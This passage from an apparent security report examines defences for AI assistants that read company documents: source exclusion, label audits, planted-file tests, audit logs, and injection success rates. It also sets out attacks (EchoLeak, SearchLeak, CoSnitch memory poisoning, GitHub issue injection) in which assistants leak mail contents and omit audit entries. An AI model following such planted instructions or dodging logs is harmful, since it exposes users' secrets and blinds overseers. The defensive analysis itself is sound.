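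Filters that look for suspicious text have trouble with newer attacks. Xu and colleagues explain that many defences depend on planted text looking odd or lacking support from other passages, but recent attacks produce fluent text that fits in with the rest of the store. They recommend that defences rely more on where text came from. Excluding text by origin does this, because the system cannot retrieve a planted document from a source it does not search, however fluent the document is.

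Another kind of defence compares the retrieved passages and relies on the genuine ones to outweigh the planted ones. One such method, RobustRAG, can guarantee a correct answer for 69–71% of the questions in one test and 31–38% in another, as long as the genuine evidence outweighs the rest. Excluding documents by origin helps meet that condition. If the firm excludes only sensitive documents, two of the three Heron passages come from outside, and an attacker who controlled both would have the majority.

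Nearly all of this research assumes that the attacker can write to the store. *ShieldRAG* (November 2026), a defence, still assumes an attacker who can add documents and understands how the system works. Write access is a realistic assumption for a public wiki or a mailbox. For a folder that only three employees can edit, the published success rates describe what could happen once an attacker had write access, but they don't measure how likely an attacker is to get it.

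### Filtering by author on GitHub

GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, already limits what AI agents can read based on who wrote it. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository (a project's collection of code). Invariant Labs described an attack on a user who has connected an AI agent to an account with one public and one private repository. The attacker puts instructions in an issue on the public repository and waits for the user to ask the agent to look at it.

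GitHub (2025) responded to the general risk by adding a "lockdown mode" to its MCP server, the software that connects agents to GitHub. In this mode, an agent working on a public repository receives content only from people with push access, meaning permission to change the repository's code directly. If the agent tries to read an issue opened by someone without push access, it gets an error. If someone with push access opened the issue, the agent can read it, but the server removes comments from people without that access. Lockdown mode does not affect private repositories.

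GitHub has a more detailed system for Agentic Workflows, its service for running AI agents on repositories. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five levels of trust.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that the project has accepted into its main code, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
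| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from people with no history in the project |
| Blocked | Content from users whom the project has blocked |

The project sets a minimum level, and a gateway outside the model removes anything below it before the agent receives the rest. Outsiders write much of the material on GitHub, and its public repositories exclude material by origin by default. Their minimum is "approved" unless the project chooses another level. Private repositories have no default minimum.

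A text's level depends on more than who wrote it. An outsider's code moves to the top level once the project merges it, and a maintainer (someone who runs the project) can raise an outsider's issue to "approved" by adding a label or, if the project allows it, a thumbs-up. This lets people admit useful outside text without trusting everything its author writes, but the protection depends on how carefully they read it. A system with such approvals should cancel them when the author edits the text, or an outsider could get a harmless issue approved and add instructions later.

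GitHub Next acknowledges that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can post content that counts as approved. The filter also does not control secrecy, so it cannot stop an agent from carrying data from one repository to another. If an instruction gets past the filter, other controls have to contain it.

Lockdown mode's check has also had a fault. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail*, some versions of the server that handled several users checked everyone's content with the first user's credentials. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* explains that the server could therefore wrongly treat an outsider's text as safe and pass it to the model. Version 1.1.2 fixed the fault.

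### Work that depends on outside text

Before GitHub introduced lockdown mode, DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called a proposal for such a filter "crude" because it would probably remove many useful contributions. GitHub tells projects to turn lockdown mode off for agents that sort incoming issues or detect spam, since they have to read what strangers write. In GitHub's *Automated Repository Maintenance*, an example agent uses the lower "unapproved" level so it can see issues from outside contributors.

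Companies have the same difficulty with email. Office 365 IT Pros notes that trusted partners send a lot of valuable information, and suggests using administrative units (groups of accounts that administrators manage together) to apply Microsoft's rule only to likely targets, such as executives. According to Microsoft's June 2026 documentation, Copilot policies don't support these units, but Asböck describes choosing which users a policy covers, so a firm can limit the rule to some of its staff.

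How many answers a block spoils depends on the questions people ask. Suppose that, of 100 questions, 70 need only internal documents, 20 need only outside email, and 10 need both. Blocking outside email entirely would spoil 30 answers. If users could ask for outside email explicitly and the assistant drew each answer from one level, only the 10 questions that need both would be affected, and users could still answer some of those in two steps. Microsoft's rule removes outside email from every answer for the users it covers, so they cannot make this choice for each question.

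A firm could also make an exception for trusted partners. GitHub lets projects name outside users whose content counts as approved. An exception for the Heron supplier would restore the assistant's access to the delivery news, but anyone who took over one of the supplier's email accounts could then get text to the assistant.

Most of a customer service team's questions concern outside email, so an assistant that excluded it would be of little use to them. The firm could instead give that team's assistant access to customers' messages and exclude board papers and other sensitive files. Executives could have an assistant that uses sensitive files but no outside text. An LLM scope violation requires both outside text and sensitive files, and each assistant would have access to only one of them.

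Either restriction may lead staff to paste the missing text into the chat themselves. For outside email, this is worse than letting the assistant retrieve it, because the sender's words become part of the user's message, and developers train models to follow instructions in users' messages.

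## Checking which sources were read and whether exclusion held

A firm that excludes board papers or outside email from its assistant also has to check that they stay out. It needs separate audits for documents with the wrong label, rules that fail to act on a correct label, and text that reaches the model by a route nobody considered.

| Audit | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Do the right documents have the right labels? | People check a random sample of documents |
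| Enforcement | Does the rule keep out the documents it covers? | A tester plants files and asks about them |
| Use | What did the model read for this answer? | An investigator examines the record of the answer |

Suppose Copilot gives an employee the Project Heron budget. A label audit could show that someone had marked the board paper General, and an enforcement audit could show that the rule lets Highly Confidential files through. A use audit might show that Copilot never read the board paper and took the figures from a project note, where an engineer had pasted them.

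People who did not apply the labels should do the label audit, since the US Defense Department's own components found far fewer faulty markings than its inspector general did. Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. Suppose the checkers pick n General documents at random and find none that should be restricted. If a share p of all General documents had the wrong label, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when

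p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After examining 300 documents, the checkers can be fairly confident that the true share of restricted documents is no higher than about 1%. But in a firm with 70,000 General documents, 1% is 700 restricted documents that the assistant can still retrieve. The checkers would have to examine about 3,000 documents to lower that limit to 70.

They can also check the same sample for outside text in documents the firm treats as internal. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, published by the security non-profit OWASP, similarly advises firms to audit their document stores regularly for hidden codes and planted data.

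### Testing a rule with planted files

To check whether the rule is enforced, a tester can extend Bertram's before-and-after test by planting two similar files, one that it should block and one that it should admit. Each file contains a fact that appears nowhere else.

1. The tester creates two files on an invented subject in the same folder and puts a different random six-digit number in each. The model can't guess the numbers or find them on the web. One file gets the label Highly Confidential and the other General.
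2. With the rule off, the tester asks for both numbers. The assistant should give both. If it can't find the restricted file, the index may be out of date, and a missing number later on would prove nothing.
3. The tester turns the rule on, waits for it to take effect, and asks again in the same words. This has to be in a new chat, because the old one already has the numbers in its history.
4. The tester repeats all this in every app where staff use the assistant, and for every folder or other location it searches.

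The question about the General file is a control. Without it, a search that had stopped working altogether would look like a successful block.

| Restricted number | Control number | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Given | The rule works in this app and location |
| Given | Given | The rule has failed |
| Missing | Missing | The search has failed, or the rule blocks too much |
| Given | Missing | The tester may have swapped the labels |

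If a rule already protects real documents, turning it off for the baseline would expose them. The tester can instead use a second account that has the same permissions but is exempt from the rule.

If the number appears in an answer, that proves exclusion failed. Its absence is weaker evidence that exclusion held, because the model may have read the restricted file and left the number out. If a faulty system reveals the number in 30% of its answers, five attempts will miss the fault 17% of the time, and ten attempts will miss it 3% of the time. The tester should therefore ask several times and check the audit record as well as the answer. The tester can also check for a notice from Copilot, which now shows the same message wherever a DLP policy restricts content, according to Microsoft's *MC1441773* (2026). If both the number and the message are missing, the search may not have found the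 file.

The tester should ask for the restricted number directly, without telling the assistant to use only approved sources. If the tester adds that instruction and the number does not appear, either the rule kept the file out or the model read the file and followed the instruction. Such a test measures whether the model follows instructions, and the model might behave differently if a retrieved email told it to reveal everything. Asking the assistant afterwards which files it read doesn't show whether the rule kept the file out, because the reply is generated text too.

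Step 4 takes the most work. Microsoft's documentation lists more than 30 places where people can use some form of Copilot, from Word and Teams to the sidebar of the Edge browser. If a firm uses five of them and keeps its content in seven kinds of location, it has up to 35 combinations to test. The rule also skips emails from before 2025, so a newly planted email can't show what happens to older ones. To test those, the tester has to ask about a real message from 2024 or earlier.

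### The fault in Sent Items and Drafts

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails with a Confidential label for firms whose DLP policies should have prevented it. Tony Redmond reports on the Office 365 for IT Pros site that customers first raised the problem on 21 January. Microsoft published a service advisory, CW1226324, on 3 February. By 10 February it was rolling out a fix, which it expected to complete by the 24th.

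According to the advisory, a "code issue" let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that inboxes were unaffected. Underhill (2026) points out in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that the firms had labels and policies in place. Neither a label audit nor a check of the policy's settings would have found anything wrong.

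An enforcement test could also have missed the fault if it covered only the inbox. Suppose the project manager sends the finance director a test email labelled Confidential, and the director asks Copilot about it. The director's copy is in the inbox, so Copilot withholds the content and the test passes. If the project manager asks the same question, Copilot finds the copy in Sent Items and summarises it, even though the message, label and rule are the same.

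Redmond remarks that Sent Items looks like an easy place to test, since confidential messages end up there. Redmond's Project Bunny test found nothing wrong because Microsoft had already fixed the fault. Redmond's organisation was among those affected, and Redmond learned of the problem only from a reader's comment.

A single test when a firm first turns the rule on would not be enough either. Redmond asked whether the fault had always existed or came with a later change. If a later change caused it, an early test would have passed in every folder. According to TechInformed, public copies of Microsoft's notices do not say when the fault was introduced or how many organisations and emails were affected. A weekly test that included Sent Items would have found the fault within about seven days of it appearing, whereas Microsoft's advisory came 13 days after the first customer reports. Office365ITPros'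 *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026) judged that Microsoft was slow to acknowledge the fault but then fixed it promptly.

The exclusion failed because Copilot processed emails that the firms had told it not to process. Microsoft said, in a statement carried by the US radio station WFMD, that users had written these emails themselves and kept them in their own folders, and it denied that the fault had widened anyone's access. This is a fair point about permission, because the users could already open the emails.

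The failure matters for injection as well as policy. TechRadar presumes that Copilot could read whole threads in these folders, including incoming messages. If the finance director had replied to the supplier's email and labelled the reply Confidential, the copy in Sent Items could have contained both the supplier's text and the firm's secrets.

### What a record of use should contain

For a use audit, the system has to record what it retrieves at the time, because an investigator can't reliably reconstruct it later. Labels change, people edit documents, and the same search may return different passages a week later. OWASP's 2025 guidance recommends detailed, immutable logs of retrieval so that firms can detect suspicious behaviour and respond quickly. Nobody can alter an immutable log, including an attacker who has taken over an administrator's account. OWASP's newer list of risks (2026)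 ranks weaknesses in vectors and embeddings ninth, according to SC Media.

A useful record of one answer would contain:

- the user and the time, which determine whose permissions and which version of the rules applied;
- the query, including any sub-queries that a model wrote, since each may have retrieved different passages;
- every chunk that the system retrieved, with its sensitivity label and its origin;
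- every chunk that the system blocked, and the rule that blocked it;
- every outbound request that followed, such as a web search, a sent message or an image that loaded from an outside address.

The recorded origin should cover everyone who could have written the text at the time, as an integrity label does. The record should also keep a copy or digital fingerprint of each chunk to identify its exact text. *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese developer's article on vector database security, describes an experiment in which a model kept reading a poisoned document after it was withdrawn, because nobody had rebuilt the searchable copy. An investigator who opened only the current source would not find the text the model had read.

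Blocked chunks are harder to record with a pre-filter because they are never ranked, so the firm can't tell which ones the question would have retrieved. Listing every blocked chunk might add thousands of entries per question. A firm could instead run the ranking again without the filter, outside the model, and record only the restricted chunks that would have reached the top k. For the Heron question, that list would contain only the board paper.

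A firm can use records like these to look for attacks as well as investigate them. In RAG spraying, the technique behind EchoLeak, the system retrieves one long email for questions on many unrelated topics. This rarely happens with ordinary emails, so an administrator could search the log for any outside message retrieved in the same week for questions about, say, staff leave, budgets and travel.

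### What Copilot's audit records contain

Microsoft logs each exchange with Copilot if a firm has auditing turned on. The main field, AccessedResources, lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed for the answer. The table compares the documented fields with the list above.

| Information needed | Copilot's audit record |
|---|---|
| User and time | Included, along with the app |
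| Query | An identification number for the message, but not its text |
| Chunks retrieved | The file or email, but not the passage |
| Sensitivity label | An identification number for the label |
| Origin | Location and type of item, but not who could have written it |
| Blocked content and rule | The item, with the policy's name and rules |
| Outbound requests | Whether Copilot searched the web, but no listed field for links or images in the answer |

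Microsoft directs administrators to two other Purview tools for the text of the prompt, so an investigator has to match records from different places. The record also leaves out the retrieved passages, which is a bigger problem for long documents. If Copilot read a 90-page contract, the record does not show whether the model received the delivery terms or a paragraph that someone had planted on page 70.

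Microsoft's documentation of the record now lists two fields that an older version did not. Status shows whether Copilot's action on an item succeeded, and XPIADetected shows whether Microsoft's software detected an injection attack in the item (XPIA stands for "cross prompt injection attack", Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection). A "true" in XPIADetected gives an investigator the likely source of an attack, but a "false" is much less useful because a missed attack would also produce it. The EchoLeak email, for example, got past Microsoft's classifier.

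The policy field strengthens the planted-file test. When the rule blocks the restricted test file, the record should list the file and the policy that blocked it. If the number is missing from the answer but the record shows a successful read and no policy, the model probably had the text and didn't repeat it.

If the supplier's email turns out to be hostile, the firm will want to find every answer that drew on it. This takes some work, since Microsoft tells administrators to export the search results and filter them by AccessedResources offline.

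### Citations and missing log entries

The citations under an answer don't reliably show what the model read. Copilot can cite a blocked file whose content it never used, and it can leave out a source that it did use. An attacker can plant an instruction to leave out a source, as happened in EchoLeak. The log of what was read has to come from the retrieval software, which handles every passage whether or not the model mentions it.

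Copilot's audit log had a similar weakness in 2025. Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, was generating log entries to test a product when he noticed on 4 July that some were missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains how to cause the fault deliberately. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a file and not link to it, Copilot produced the summary but the log showed no access to the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read files unnoticed. Korman tested only requests from users, but an instruction in a retrieved email might have had the same effect.

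Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It declined to give the flaw a number in CVE, the public catalogue of security faults, because the fix reached customers automatically. In a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to tell customers. Korman objected that firms could be relying on incomplete logs in lawsuits or to meet legal duties, such as the US rules on health records. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier.

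Korman's criticism is persuasive because an automatic fix does not restore the missing entries. A firm investigating a leak from before 18 August 2025 needs to know that Copilot may have read a file even if the log doesn't list it. Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) repeated the test after the fix, asking for a summary without a link or reference, and found the files in the log.

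Logs of administrators' actions have had gaps too. Datadog Security Labs found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Microsoft's Copilot Studio failed to record some changes to custom assistants, including changes to their sharing, authentication and logging settings. Microsoft restored the entries by 5 October, but Datadog later found that Copilot Studio was again logging two of the four reported event types inconsistently. When a firm runs a planted-file test of its rules, it can also test its logs by checking that every question has a matching record.

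### What the records leave out

Even a complete log would show only what the system retrieved, not what influenced the answer. Suppose the assistant says Project Heron will deliver in March, and the log lists the supplier's email, the project note and the board paper. If both the email and the note mention March, the log can't show which the model relied on. If neither does, the model may have made the date up.

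An investigator can test whether a passage influenced the answer by running the question again without it. If the assistant says March in nine out of ten runs with the email and in none without it, the email probably caused the answer. This test works only if the firm has kept the exact text of the context and can still use the same version of the model. It can also give a false negative when two passages both contain the date, because removing either one alone changes nothing, so the investigator also has to remove both together.

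Detailed records also create risks. A log that stores the text of every retrieved chunk contains copies of the firm's secrets, so it needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive document in it. Storing fingerprints instead of text reduces that risk, but then nobody can rerun the question unless the firm has kept old versions of its documents. According to the law firm Redgrave, which Office365ITPros cites, if a record shows that Copilot consulted a file for a user, the other side in a lawsuit could demand that file as possibly relevant, even if Copilot accessed it only briefly during a search.

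Logs usually help only after the harm has happened. In EchoLeak, the secret leaked as soon as the victim's browser loaded an image, so an alert one minute later could not have stopped that theft. It could still have led an administrator to delete the email before the victim's next question retrieved it.

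## What injected text can still do once the model reads it

An attacker may still be able to misuse the assistant even if every document has the right label and every exclusion rule works. This argument assumes that a useful assistant has to read some text that outsiders could have written. A model sometimes follows instructions in such text, and marking the text as untrusted makes this less frequent but doesn't stop it. If these claims are true, the harm an attacker can do depends on what else the assistant can read and on what it can send or change.

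The first claim is too strong. An assistant that answers questions about holiday allowances needs only the firm's HR policies, and 70 of the 100 questions in the earlier company assistant example needed only internal documents. But a weaker version is hard to dispute. Employees forward suppliers' emails and paste from them, so a firm that excludes every outside source still can't be sure its assistant reads no outside text. And an assistant for customer service or purchasing needs outside text for most of its work.

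### Marking outside text in the prompt

When a prompt has to include outside text, the developer can mark that text to help the model tell it apart from the user's request. In 2024, Microsoft researchers proposed several ways of doing this under the name spotlighting. In the simplest, the developer puts a delimiter, or marker, before and after the passage and tells the model to ignore any instructions in between. Datamarking puts an unusual character between all the words, so the whole passage is marked. Encoding rewrites the passage in a form such as Base64, a string of letters, digits and symbols that looks nothing like an ordinary instruction, and the model has to decode it before using it.

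In the Heron prompt, an attacker who could guess the closing delimiter could put a copy of it halfway through the supplier's email. The rest of the email would then seem to come from the firm. Using a new random delimiter for each prompt prevents this. Datamarking and encoding don't depend on where a passage ends, but weaker models make mistakes when they decode encoded text.

The researchers reported that spotlighting cut the success rate of injection from more than 50% to less than 2% on OpenAI models that are now several generations old. An attacker who knows how a system marks text can write injections that take the marking into account. Ye and colleagues found a similar weakness in the role tags of current chat models.

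A mark is a request that the model processes together with the hostile text, and like other requests in the prompt, it works only some of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on deliberately difficult workplace tasks, which OpenAI ran with and without an instruction to get the user's approval before certain actions. The instruction lowered the rate of unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but the rate of data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the instruction and 4.5% with it.

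A filter that removes the supplier's email before the model reads it can fail because the email is mislabeled or arrives by a route the filter doesn't cover, and the firm can audit for both problems. Marking the email instead can fail because of how the attacker phrases it, which the firm can't control, but marking keeps the supplier's delivery news in the prompt. It can also help with false statements, because a model that can tell which passage came from the supplier can attribute the delivery date to the supplier instead of stating it as fact.

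### How often models follow injected instructions

Published success rates are hard to compare because testers set different tasks and allow different numbers of attempts. OpenAI reports two figures for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous generation, so 0.21% of single attacks succeeded. In tests by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

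The second figure is higher partly because a case counts as a success if any of the 15 attempts works. The tests also used different attacks. OpenAI's internal test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also trains its models against, so Astra had already been trained against that kind of attacker. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from contests it ran earlier in 2026. Those attacks predate Astra's release, so the 8.5% does not measure what attackers could do after studying the finished model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who analyse a large public competition of this type, include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and British governments' AI institutes. The companies whose models face such tests therefore have some part in designing them.

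Indirect attacks, which come through outside content, are the relevant ones for a retrieval system, and they succeeded against Astra about 20 times as often as direct attacks. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which users tried to override the operator's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation.

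Results for Anthropic's models vary even more with the task. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the 319-page document on the later Claude Fable 5, reports that attackers who adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time on coding tasks.

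| Model | Task | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with extra safeguards | Operating a screen | Up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
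| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, tools and screen | Up to 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools and screen | Up to 15 | 8.5% |

Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but has a higher rate for coding, possibly because its test was harder. The table is therefore a poor guide to which company's model is safest. It is better evidence of progress within a single test, and in both such comparisons the newer model did much better. Progress can also be uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

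None of these tasks closely resembles an employee asking about Project Heron. A test described by Willison (2026), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", comes closer. An email assistant running on Opus 4.6 held a secret, and its prompt told it never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email's contents. About 6,000 attacks on it failed. When the same model was operating a graphical interface, nearly one attack in five succeeded, so the setting seems to matter a great deal.

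By the 3/n rule used earlier for label audits, 6,000 failures suggest a true success rate below about 0.05%, but only if future attackers are no better than the people who took part. OpenAI tested GPT-Red, an automated attacker, against the older GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Repeated failures by people are therefore weak evidence about what an automated attacker could do.

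### What repeated attempts add

The formula used earlier for RAG spraying also applies to repeated attempts, as long as no attempt affects another. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. For an even chance of success, an attacker would need about 18 attempts at the previous generation's rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's test, but about 330 at Astra's 0.21%.

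In a retrieval system, a planted email gets another chance to work each time an employee's question retrieves it, so the attacker may not have to do anything more. Suppose an attacker emails everyone at the firm, the email comes up for 5% of questions, and the model follows its instructions 1% of the time it reads them. Each question then has a 0.05% chance of the attack succeeding. If the staff ask 2,000 questions a month, the chance of at least one success that month is about 63%.

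Real attempts are often not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong in either direction. When Opus 4.6 was operating a screen, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% after 200 attempts. Starting from the same 17.8%, the formula gives 79% after eight attempts and nearly 100% after 200.

The likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Imagine that the model never gives way in half of all scenarios and gives way 2% of the time in the other half. The average is still 1% per attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario is

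½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

In half of the scenarios, the attacker gains nothing by trying again. Resending the same text also gains the attacker little, because a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again.

The estimate is instead too low if the attacker learns from failures. An attacker can subscribe to the same assistant as the firm, practise on it in private and send only the text that worked. The firm would then see a single attempt with a far better than 1% chance of success. The same text may also let the attacker steal from other firms that use the assistant.

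### The three harms when sensitive documents are excluded

Suppose the firm uses a pre-filter to keep sensitive documents away from its assistant. The Heron context then holds the project note, the public web page and the supplier's email, which the attacker wrote.

The attacker can still cause a false answer. Excluding the board paper may make one more likely, since the paper might have contained the correct delivery date and contradicted the email. The web page that replaces it could come from the same attacker and repeat the false date. Even a model that never follows planted instructions could then give that date as its answer. Xu and colleagues point out that detecting injection and training the model better can reduce harmful behaviour once a passage has reached the model, but neither prevents an attacker from poisoning the document store. Excluding sensitive documents also doesn't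 stop planted text from making an assistant refuse to answer.

The exclusion helps most against theft, because an attacker can steal only what the assistant can still read. This may be much more than the three passages in the context. If the assistant can run further searches, an injected instruction can tell it to look for something more valuable. The attacker could then reach everything the employee may open except the restricted class (P(u) \ R). For the finance director, that might include budget figures an engineer pasted into a project note, an unlabelled draft of the board paper and anything else the labels missed. The attacker also needs an exfiltration channel, so these documents are at much less risk if the assistant can't send messages or load outside addresses.

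Excluding sensitive documents does almost nothing to stop injected text from causing unwanted actions. According to OpenAI, the attacks in Gray Swan's test aimed at data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised financial transactions. Of these, only data theft depends on the model having access to sensitive documents.

Excluding the board paper could also remove a safeguard. If the paper sets a limit on payments to the supplier, an assistant that had read it might detect that a new invoice exceeds the limit. This is a reason to put such limits in the payment system, where they apply regardless of what the assistant has read.

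### Instructions that arrive by a link or from memory

Source exclusion applies to documents, but an attacker can also get instructions to the model without one. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the data-security software vendor Varonis, describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search page that began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a search query, which the page filled in for the user. Varonis found that Copilot treated the query as instructions as well as search terms, so an employee who clicked the link gave Copilot the attacker's instructions without typing anything.

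The injected text instructed Copilot to search the employee's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. Copilot normally turned image code into harmless text, but only after it had finished writing the answer, when the browser had already requested the image. As in EchoLeak, the request went through an approved domain, in this case Microsoft's Bing, so the browser allowed it. Bing's servers then fetched the image from the attacker's server, using an address that contained the stolen text. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it.

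Varonis did not test source exclusion. In the attack it describes, the instructions reached Copilot as if they were the employee's own question, so a rule against outside documents would not have stopped them. Exclusion could only have reduced what Copilot found. Varonis lists salary information and acquisition plans among the files at risk, and a rule that blocked files with sensitive labels could have protected those if they were labeled correctly and the rule covered the search page.

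The theft that Varonis demonstrated would have been harder to prevent that way. It took the subject line of an email, which in the example contained a security code. Online services send such codes in automatic emails that usually have no sensitivity label, so a block-list would have admitted the message. Even if the email had been labelled, its subject line might have been stolen, because sensitivity labels do not protect metadata. The measure most likely to have protected the code is a rule against outside email, because the code came from an outside sender. Microsoft designed its version of this rule to keep hostile instructions out, but the rule also keeps the contents of outside emails away from whoever is directing the assistant.

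Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes flaws in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, that Varonis reported in December 2025 and Microsoft fixed on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone used them in a real attack. One flaw again involved a link, which made Copilot run the attacker's instructions as soon as the page loaded and keep running them even if the user closed the tab immediately. Copilot could search the user's connected accounts, such as Gmail and Google Drive, and send out the results by opening a web address that contained them. In one test it retrieved an email with a password in plain text.

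Here too, excluding untrusted documents would not have kept the instructions out. Disconnecting Gmail would have kept the model from accessing the password, and Varonis recommends connecting only the apps that people need. This form of source exclusion requires no labels and also covers documents that nobody has recognised as sensitive.

Another CoSnitch flaw began with a web page. When a user asked Copilot to summarise the page, hidden text on it made Copilot save an instruction in its memory, which holds notes about the user that Copilot adds to later conversations. The user received a normal summary, but the saved instruction affected every later chat and survived a change of password or device. According to the United Nations University (UNU), the only reliable remedy was for users to review and reset the memory themselves. In one of Varonis's examples, the altered memory made Copilot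 describe a security flaw as harmless. Copilot can give such a false answer without any secret being stolen or any planted document being present when the user asks the question.

A rule excluding web pages would have stopped this attack at the start, but only by blocking the summary the user had asked for. Adding the rule a day later would have had no effect, because the attacker's text was already in the user's memory store. Researchers have attacked the memories of other AI agents in a similar way. Xu and colleagues classify this as a kind of poisoning, since the planted records influence what the agent later retrieves, plans and does. A firm that excludes sources by origin therefore has to decide whether its assistant may save anything it has read in them.

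### When the remaining risk may be acceptable

The danger may be smaller than this section has implied, because newer models have done better in recent tests. In Gray Swan's test, attacks succeeded less than a third as often against GPT-6 Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for injection. OpenAI also gave its models a browsing task on a computer with a simulated message board, where planted messages urged them to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the messages 52% of the time and Astra never did, although OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to bring out such behaviour.

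Developers also combine several defences. If a filter on incoming text and a check on outgoing links each missed one attack in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. The real figure is likely to be worse, because attackers look for inputs that defeat every layer at once. Extra safeguards on Opus 4.6 reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. SearchLeak still offers some support for layering. Varonis notes that the attack needed three separate weaknesses, so a working defence at any one stage would have stopped it.

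Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a successful injection would do. Suppose planted text reaches a firm's model 50 times a year and the model follows it 0.2% of the time. The firm can expect one successful injection every ten years. If the assistant only summarises public product reviews, the result might be a misleading summary that someone corrects in an hour, and stricter exclusion would hardly be worth the lost information. If the assistant can make a payment of £200,000, the same rate means an average loss of £20,000 a year, though the firm would lose the full £200,000 at once.

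An average is also a poor guide when attackers decide how many attempts to make, since they will make more where there is more to gain. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), OpenAI introduced a model trained to resist new attacks but still expected injection to remain a problem for its browser agent. Willison agrees that such training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. By that standard, an assistant could read the Heron supplier's email if it drafts a reply for the project manager to check, but should not if it pays the supplier's invoices without a check.

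## Carrying labels through to answers and actions

It may be safe to let an assistant send email when it has read only the HR policy, but not when it has read a message from an outsider. A firm can therefore make the assistant's permitted actions depend on what it has read. Every document gets a sensitivity label and an integrity label, and software outside the model carries these labels over to whatever the model writes, a process called label propagation. The software checks the resulting labels before anything leaves the system or changes a file. Because this check runs outside the model, text planted in a document cannot switch it off.

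Suppose Chen, who works for the supplier, sends the Project Heron email to Ana, the project manager, and Ben, the finance director. For simplicity, only Ana and Ben may open the board paper. Once the model has read both documents, its output takes the join of their labels, the least strict label that is at least as strict as each:

(untrusted, {Ana, Ben, Chen}) ⊔ (trusted, {Ana, Ben}) = (untrusted, {Ana, Ben})

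The output is untrusted because Chen could have influenced it, and Chen isn't allowed to read it because it could reveal the board paper. The software can't tell which document the model relied on for a given sentence, so it gives this label to everything the model writes from then on.

### The two rules in FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES (2025), which works this way. It controls an agent, a model that repeatedly chooses a tool, such as one for sending email, and receives the result. FIDES labels every message, tool result and tool argument. Before it runs a tool, it can apply two rules.

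The rule for consequential actions allows a tool call only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. If the choice of tool has integrity label ℓ₀ and the arguments have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the condition is

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = trusted

The confidentiality rule allows information to leave only if everyone who would receive it may read it. If R is the set of recipients and S the set of people who may read the information, the condition is

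R ⊆ S

Suppose the model has read both Heron documents and then tries to do one of three things.

| Action | Rule for consequential actions | Confidentiality rule |
|---|---|---|
| Email a summary to Ben | Blocks it | Allows it |
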